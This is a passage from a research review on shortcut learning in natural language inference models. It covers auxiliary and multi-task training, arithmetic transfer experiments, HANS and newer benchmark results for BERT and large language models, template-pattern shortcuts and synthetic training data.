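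*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the second task is to predict the suspected shortcut. The encoder's output is split into two parts, one for each task, and each task's head receives only its own part. This is meant to collect the shortcut's features in the part that the main task does not use. The approach turns Hu and colleagues' problem into a possible solution, but only if the two parts are separate and someone has identified and labelled the shortcut.

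Both remedies depart from the usual design for language models, where every head reads the same vector.

### Arithmetic as a test of which tasks go together

Neither account identifies which second tasks would make the core feature easier to learn. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from arithmetic, where tasks have exact answers and the researchers could vary them one at a time. They trained small transformers on nested expressions, such as the maximum of 3 and the minimum of 7, 4 and 9, and had the models write out the intermediate steps. The operations included maximum, minimum, median, and addition and multiplication modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n). For each mixture of tasks, the researchers found the smallest model that could learn it reliably.

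Addition was one of the hardest operations to learn alone, but it became much easier alongside the right second task:

| Target task | Added task | Effect on the model size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, n not prime | Multiplication | 3.6 times smaller |
| Addition, n prime | Multiplication | No benefit |
| Multiplication, n prime or not | Maximum | 3.3 times smaller |
| Multiplication, n prime | Addition and maximum | About 1.3 times larger |
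| Addition | Alternating addition and subtraction | No benefit |

Similarity between tasks was a poor predictor of whether a second task would help. Alternating addition and subtraction closely resembles addition, yet it did not help. Multiplication helped only when n had divisors other than 1 and itself. When n is 42, for instance, multiplication led the model to cluster numbers by their remainders when divided by 2 and 3. These clusters also help with addition, since the sum of two even numbers is even. When n is 43, which is prime, there are no such clusters to learn, and neither task helped the other.

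The researchers replaced the addition table with a random one to check that properties of numbers caused the benefit. Training on maximum and median had made ordinary addition much easier to learn, but it made the random table harder. The combined model got at most about 20% of the random sums right according to the paper's figures, although its text gives 60%. Either way, the two auxiliary tasks helped or hurt depending on whether the target task had the structure they taught.

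Role labelling helped BERT on HANS only when Cengiz and Yuret trained the model on it and NLI together. The order of training mattered less for arithmetic. Both et al. trained a model on addition and multiplication, then gradually removed the multiplication. It reached over 95% on addition, while a model of the same size trained only on addition stayed at about 15%. In a similar experiment, a model trained on maximum and median forgot those tasks after it switched to addition, but kept its representation of numbers. The difference may be because addition continued to use what the model had learned from the earlier tasks, whereas most of MNLI does little to reward keeping track of roles.

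These results mostly show how large a model has to be, but a smaller experiment comes closer to measuring reliance on a shortcut. The researchers trained models on 900 sets of three numbers and tested them on the sums of 100 other sets. Models trained only on sums got about 50% of the test sums right when training stopped early. Models that also learned the maximum and median of the same 900 sets got all the test sums right. The extra labels did not include any new sums, so the improvement must have come from a better representation of numbers. With longer training, models could also learn to add from sums alone, but they had to be much larger.

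Earlier work found smaller and less consistent effects. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained models on five arithmetic tasks together and found that multiplication and square roots improved a lot, while subtraction became slightly worse. The paper says its results may not apply to larger models or to language, where answers can be ambiguous. Still, the results show that a second task can be useless or harmful even when it contains no shortcut.

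### Which conditions hold for language tasks?

Kulkarni and colleagues' account applies when the second task rewards the core feature more than the spurious one, the shared part of the model is too small to carry both freely, and the model can do the second task reasonably well. Pre-trained language models meet the last condition. Their shared part is probably too large to meet the second, since BERT-base passes 768 numbers to its heads and an NLI shortcut may need very few of them. Whether the core feature is rewarded more depends on the task, and this is unclear for masked-word prediction. To predict a missing "not" in MNLI, or the name of a religion in an online comment, the encoder has to represent the same words that serve as shortcuts.

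Hu and colleagues' account applies under four conditions. The second task needs a feature that is irrelevant to the target task, the feature still predicts the target label in training, this correlation later changes, and the encoder would not have made the feature as easy to use without the second task. The last condition may explain why their warning applies less strongly to pre-trained models. BERT can already detect negation and shared words before fine-tuning, so a second task that rewards these features may do little to increase its reliance on them as shortcuts.

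The experiments with QQP and MNLI fit this explanation. Attending to shared words helps a model on both datasets, yet in Tu and colleagues' experiments BERT did worse on HANS without QQP as an auxiliary dataset. Training on QQP apparently helped in some way that outweighed any added reliance on shared words.

Word overlap in QQP also differs from the shortcuts that Hu and colleagues describe. It is shared by two datasets, like the shortcuts found in several question-answering datasets, but it is not the core feature of either task. Multi-task training does not push a model away from such a shortcut unless one of the datasets, such as PAWS, contains enough examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

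Someone choosing an auxiliary task can partly check in advance whether it will help or add shortcuts. They could train a model on the auxiliary task alone, run it on the target dataset, and measure how well its answers predict the target labels. A strong correlation means that the target head can lower its training loss by using the auxiliary task's features. It does not show whether those features are core or spurious, so the next step would be to look at the examples where the auxiliary answers and target labels disagree. If the auxiliary answer is a poor guide on those examples and they are rare in training, the task is a risky choice.

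## Do large language models trained on many tasks still use shortcuts?

Large language models still use shortcuts, but word overlap alone no longer misleads the best of them. In 2024, GPT-4 got about 98% of the lexical overlap pairs in HANS right, and models tested in late 2026 score 93% to 98% on new NLI items written without the best-known cues. Smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, still get more than half of the non-entailment pairs in HANS wrong after fine-tuning on MNLI. It is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from training on many tasks, because the newer models also differ from BERT in size, pre-training data and how people use them.

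### Instruction tuning as multi-task training

Instruction tuning trains a pre-trained language model on many labelled datasets at once, each rewritten as text with an instruction. For MNLI, the instruction might ask whether the second sentence follows from the first, and the model has to write "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, point out that the loss is an ordinary multi-task loss:

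L = E_k [ E_(x,y) ℓ(F(r_k, x), y) ]

Here r_k is the instruction for task k, x and y are an input and answer from that task's dataset, F is the model, and ℓ is the usual loss on the words of the answer. The two E's average over tasks and over examples. The model has no separate heads, so the tasks share every parameter. It also has no single target task, because it is meant to follow instructions for tasks it has not trained on. Mueller and colleagues used 619 tasks, compared with four in Tu and colleagues' experiments.

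A low rate of shortcut use in an instruction-tuned model could have several causes besides the number of tasks. Larger model size and longer pre-training improved RoBERTa's results on HANS without any auxiliary task. The instruction-tuning data may also include the task being tested. For example, *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2025) took MNLI and QQP examples from Flan 2021, an instruction-tuning collection. A model trained on such a collection has been exposed to MNLI's shortcuts even without later fine-tuning on MNLI. Finally, the wording of the prompt can change the result more than any training method described so far.

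### The Shortcut Suite

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from 2023 on Shortcut Suite, a collection of challenge sets. Three of the sets are samples of 3,000 pairs, one from each part of HANS. The table gives accuracy with no examples in the prompt, rounded to whole percentages. In the HANS columns, the first number is for pairs where the correct answer is entailment, and the second is for pairs where it is not.

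| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 97% / 100% | 96% / 74% | 97% / 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76% | 81% / 98% | 89% / 49% | 78% / 47% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57% | 70% / 84% | 59% / 58% | 68% / 40% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 58% | 67% / 41% | 62% / 54% | 78% / 35% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54% | 99% / 42% | 100% / 6% | 96% / 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 54% / 96% | 58% / 74% | 49% / 76% |

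GPT-4 largely solved the lexical overlap part and averaged about 90% across all three parts, but it got a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs wrong. LLaMA2-Chat-13B behaved much like BERT, answering "entailment" to nearly every subsequence and constituent pair. Mistral-7B scored high on non-entailed pairs, but this is less impressive because it also rejected about half of the pairs where entailment was correct.

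LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs depended heavily on the prompt. It fell from 40.7% to 3.6% with three MNLI examples in the prompt, and rose to 69.7% when the researchers instead asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The model's weights were the same each time, so we can learn little from a single score about how instruction tuning changed them.

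Step-by-step reasoning does not always remove the shortcut. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers" restated the premise, and wrongly answered "entailment". Reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 80.0% to 94.0%, but lowered it on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%.

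Yuan and colleagues also altered ordinary MNLI pairs in ways meant to leave the label unchanged. When they added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. They attribute this to a shortcut linking negation words to particular labels. Accuracy alone does not show whether GPT-4 switched to "contradiction", as that shortcut predicts, or to "neutral" because the premise did not mention colours. One of the six added phrases, "and history never change", is also not obviously true. The drop shows that GPT-4 was easy to distract, but it is weaker evidence of a learned shortcut than the HANS results.

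They conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern in several other studies. The LLaMA2 results with three examples in the prompt are weak support for this, because none of the three models could do the task. Their average accuracy on all HANS pairs was 57% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 58% for the 13-billion one and 51% for the 70-billion one. On non-entailed pairs, accuracy fell with size, from 56% to 24% to 3%, mostly because the larger models answered "entailment" more consistently. GPT-4 did far better than all three.

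### Newer models and combined cues

More recent models do not all match GPT-4 on HANS. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, used its lexical overlap pairs as a baseline for a harder benchmark, MB-Ben, in which several cues in the same item all point towards "entailment". They chose five cues:

- the hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise
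- most of the words overlap
- the two sentences score as very similar in meaning
- one of them contains a word such as "might"
- the hypothesis uses "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation

They first checked that each cue still affected GPT-5.1. For example, on 3,000 MNLI pairs with very similar sentences and equal numbers of each label, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" 40.7% of the time, although only 33.3% of the pairs had that label. They then filled templates with names, occupations and actions to make 6,000 items containing all five cues and another 6,000 containing three. The table gives accuracy without examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning.

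| Model | MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 68.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 65.5% | 49.6% | 34.2% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls rapidly as the number of cues grows. Part of the fall occurs because HANS has two labels and MB-Ben has three, so guessing gives 50% on HANS but only 33% on MB-Ben. Qwen3-235B scored about halfway between guessing and perfect on both HANS and the three-cue items, so going from one cue to three made no clear difference. On the five-cue items it scored only 30% of the way from guessing to perfect, a drop that the number of labels doesn't explain.

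Reasoning helped some models a lot with three cues, but hardly any with five:

| Model | Three cues, no reasoning | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, no reasoning | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

The labels may explain much of the difficulty with five cues. In a typical entailed item, the premise is that Morgan is a plumber and "he" builds furniture, and the hypothesis is that he might build furniture. The neutral items are almost the same, except that the premise never uses "he". Sun and colleagues label them neutral because Morgan could be a woman. But a reader could reasonably assume that "he" refers to the only person mentioned, without relying on a stereotype about plumbers. A model that read every pronoun this way and made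 no other mistakes would score 67%, and none of the models scored higher. The pronouns don't explain all the mistakes, since the models also made more mistakes on contradictions than on entailed items.

Small models can still do poorly even on HANS, the original test. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 52.3%, close to guessing. Strengthening the parts of the network that track certain grammatical relations raised the score only to 54.9%.

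Larger models still struggle with harder grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, which described either plausible or implausible events. At a high level of complexity, Claude correctly answered 18.0% of the hardest questions about plausible sentences without reasoning and 58.8% with it. On easy questions at the same level, reasoning improved Claude's accuracy by 49 percentage points for implausible sentences and 14 for plausible ones, which suggests that Claude had been relying on plausibility instead of grammar. Gemini and DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern.

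### Cues in newly written items

A model may also do well on an old benchmark because its pre-training data included the answers. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate this from shortcut learning by testing eight large models on items none of them could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, following either MNLI's instructions and examples or instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those where every label matched the intended one.

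They tested each model on the complete items and again after removing all the nouns, which often leaves people unable to tell what the answer should be. To compare the results they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy after removal − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

| Model | Accuracy, MNLI style | Accuracy, cue-free | R without nouns, MNLI style | R without nouns, cue-free |
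|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% | 94.6% | 73 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% | 93.9% | 50 | 42 |

With nouns removed, all eight models did relatively better on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, still got about 81% of the MNLI-style items right, compared with 63% of the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words like "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. This is what should happen if the models were using such words as cues.

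Memorisation explains the results less well. None of the models had seen the new items, yet when words were missing, most models retained about as much accuracy on the new MNLI-style items as on MNLI itself. Because the OLMo models' pre-training data is public, the researchers could also search similar data for the premises of older test items. When words were missing, accuracy held up no better on items whose premises appeared there than on the others.

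These models scored 93% to 98% on complete cue-free items, so they can do ordinary NLI without the familiar cues. Filtering probably made the items easier, because the researchers discarded any on which a volunteer disagreed. There are only 148 cue-free items, and they were written by language models, which can leave cues of their own. Even so, models can now solve most short, clearly labelled NLI items.

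The tests with missing words show that models can use the cues, but not that the cues override the meaning of a complete sentence. If someone had to guess a label without seeing the nouns, it would be sensible to use "not" as evidence. So a model can use cues in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test and still have little trouble with complete items. In HANS, by contrast, the sentences are complete, and a model that follows the heuristic gets the answer wrong.

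Training on many tasks did not remove the difference between benchmarks. When nouns were removed from the text, RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, while a RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets kept 24% on Adversarial NLI, where people wrote the hypotheses to fool a model. The large models that answered without reasoning kept 36% to 70% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Grok 4.7, the only large model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI, though its figures come from only 400 items per task.

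### When sentence patterns stand for subjects

Training on many tasks can create a shortcut that a single dataset does not contain. Instruction-tuning collections often put each dataset's examples into a fixed set of templates, so the pattern of a sentence can reveal which task or subject it belongs to. A model could learn to respond to the pattern and rely less on the prompt's meaning.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact, such as a place's country or a creative work's genre, its own sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on reworded prompts and on prompts that used the sequence from a different type of fact. The table shows simplified examples from the paper, and the training sentences were longer.

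| Wording | Example | 7B, usual pattern | 7B, other subject's pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "Where is Paris located?" | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
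| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy on the original wording fell by 41 to 54 points when a question used another subject's pattern, even though the model had learned the fact. Replacing words with their antonyms hardly affected accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same. The 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones. In Shaib and colleagues' best-known example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but accuracy on random words was low in the experiment, so this answer was not typical.

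The design probably exaggerates the effect, because real instructions usually specify the kind of answer required and these training sentences did not. To avoid giving away the subject, the researchers worded every sentence as a vague statement that one thing is associated with another, which left unclear whether the answer should be a country, a continent or something else. There were about twice as many examples as subjects, so some subjects presumably had more than one fact. For those subjects, the pattern was the only way to tell which fact the sentence called for, so a model that used it was using the best evidence available.

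Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used templates from FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection in OLMo 2's training data. For sentiment classification, they replaced words in the templates with synonyms and compared templates from inside and outside the domain. Accuracy fell from 85% with inside templates to 48% with outside ones for OLMo 2 7B, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. On an NLI dataset, the gaps were 15 and 23 points.

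These gaps are hard to interpret because Shaib and colleagues did not know which templates each model had seen with which examples. They counted a template as inside the domain if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as outside if it did not. A model that is merely inconsistent across phrasings would also do better on synonyms of the templates it had already got right. Some samples also appear to be tiny. GPT-4o-mini's sentiment scores inside the domain (100%, 50%, 25% and 88%) are consistent with only eight test cases. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They also did not test reasoning models.

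The controlled experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to associate sentence patterns with subjects, and the researchers found that such associations can also affect whether a model refuses a request. Hu and colleagues' warning about multi-task training applies here too, except that the spurious feature marks which task an example came from, rather than being something another task needs the model to represent. Shaib and colleagues recommend using more varied sentence patterns within each subject, which should weaken the association.

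### Fine-tuning on one dataset again

Fine-tuning a large model on MNLI can bring back the BERT pattern, as it did when Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on a few examples. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two models on a small part of MNLI:

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS, entailment correct | HANS, entailment wrong |
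|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With written advice | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | With written advice | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

With ordinary training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.6% on HANS. RoBERTa-base, a far smaller model, scored 74.1% after Tu and colleagues trained it on all of MNLI for 20 epochs. Llama's lower score could be due to its small training sample, which would contain few counterexamples.

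The method in the other rows uses a written description of the right approach and another of the shortcut. Its loss is

L = L_0 + λ(L_+ − γL_−)

where L_0 is the usual loss, L_+ is the loss when the good advice precedes the example, and L_− is the loss when the bad advice does. The minus sign trains the model to be less likely to give the training answer when told to follow the shortcut. At test time the model gets no advice. The method raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs by 5 to 8 points and barely lowered it on entailed ones, so a general shift towards "non-entailment" cannot explain the gain. It does require someone to know the shortcut well enough to describe it.

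Synthetic data might be expected to make matters worse, since a model that relies on a shortcut could write training examples that reinforce it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama 2 7B in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned six copies as NLI classifiers on different amounts of MNLI, from none to about 392,000 examples.
2. They fine-tuned another copy to write MNLI-style pairs for a given label, and generated 1.8 million of them.
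3. They trained each classifier further on up to 73,080 synthetic pairs, or on the same number of original MNLI pairs, and tested it on MNLI and HANS.

They expected synthetic data to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS. This happened clearly only for the classifier that started with 20,000 MNLI examples. HANS accuracy also fell for the classifier that started with all of MNLI, but not steadily as synthetic data increased. In most settings, synthetic data helped less on HANS than original data did, or hurt more, but the difference was smaller than they expected.

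Their counts of word overlap suggest why. When all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise, the label was entailment in 92% of the synthetic pairs and 90% of the original MNLI pairs, so the synthetic data supported the shortcut about as strongly. Complete overlap was also about twice as common in the synthetic data, so 73,080 synthetic pairs would contain about 89 counterexamples, compared with 45 in the same number of MNLI pairs. Nobody checked the labels of the synthetic counterexamples, so some may have been wrong.

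Zhang and Pavlick also built a biased set in which every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Training on it pushed accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS towards zero. So synthetic data can strengthen the shortcut when it contains no counterexamples, but unfiltered output from a model trained on MNLI was much less biased than this set.

### The number and mix of tasks

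Training on several tasks does not by itself prevent shortcut learning. In their study with Flan data, Sun and colleagues trained two models on a general dialogue dataset plus 10,000 examples from each of five other datasets, covering NLI, paraphrase, sentiment and question answering. They then tried to remove the shortcuts from the training data. A program identified suspicious features, such as negation words, and a language model rewrote examples until each feature appeared about equally often with every label.

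| Model | Training data | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rebalanced | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 65.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Rebalanced | 67.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the examples within the tasks raised scores slightly, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points over three runs, so the gains are probably real. But models of this size are still far from solving PAWS. If the pairs are from Wikipedia, always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 56%.

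Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on HANS after training on this mixture (69.4%) as it did when Gao and colleagues trained it on MNLI alone (69.6%). The two studies used different data and procedures, and the models' MNLI scores were 8 points apart, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, the scores show no sign of a large benefit from the extra tasks.

Mueller and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment on the mix of tasks. They used the same pre-trained T5 model and the same 619 training tasks throughout, but changed how many examples each task contributed and how often it was sampled during training. They then tested the model on 93 unseen tasks, either with three examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or after fine-tuning on up to 40 examples.

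Performance on unseen tasks improved with both methods as the limit on examples per task fell from 5,000 to 10. Instruction tuning made the model better at following prompts but worse at learning new tasks through fine-tuning than it had been after pre-training alone. Mueller and colleagues attribute this decline to forgetting. The sampling schemes that did best on new examples from the training tasks also did best at in-context learning, so the balance between large and small datasets mattered too.

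These experiments measure general performance on unseen tasks, and a higher score could come from better shortcuts as easily as from better understanding. The finding about small samples is still relevant to shortcut learning, because a model tuned on ten examples per task has little chance to learn a dataset's shortcuts or to learn from its counterexamples. By Zhang and Pavlick's counts for MNLI, 5,000 examples would include about three non-entailment pairs with complete word overlap, and ten examples would almost certainly include none. The behaviour of a model tuned on so few examples would then depend mostly on pre-training when it is tested on HANS.

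Bhasin, Ossowski and colleagues (2024), in *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?*, studied the order of training tasks using mathematical functions instead of language. Models learned difficult functions more efficiently when training gradually introduced harder functions while still mixing in earlier ones. This result concerns how quickly models learn from examples in a prompt, and doesn't show which of two rules they choose when both fit the examples.

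Song and colleagues' survey lists instruction tuning as a possible cause of shortcuts, but notes that research on this was still scarce in 2024. Researchers could test the effect of multi-task training directly by fine-tuning copies of one pre-trained model on the same MNLI examples with 0, 10, 100 or 600 other tasks, keeping the total amount of training constant. They would need to run each condition several times, include one version without auxiliary data resembling HANS, and score entailed and non-entailed pairs separately.
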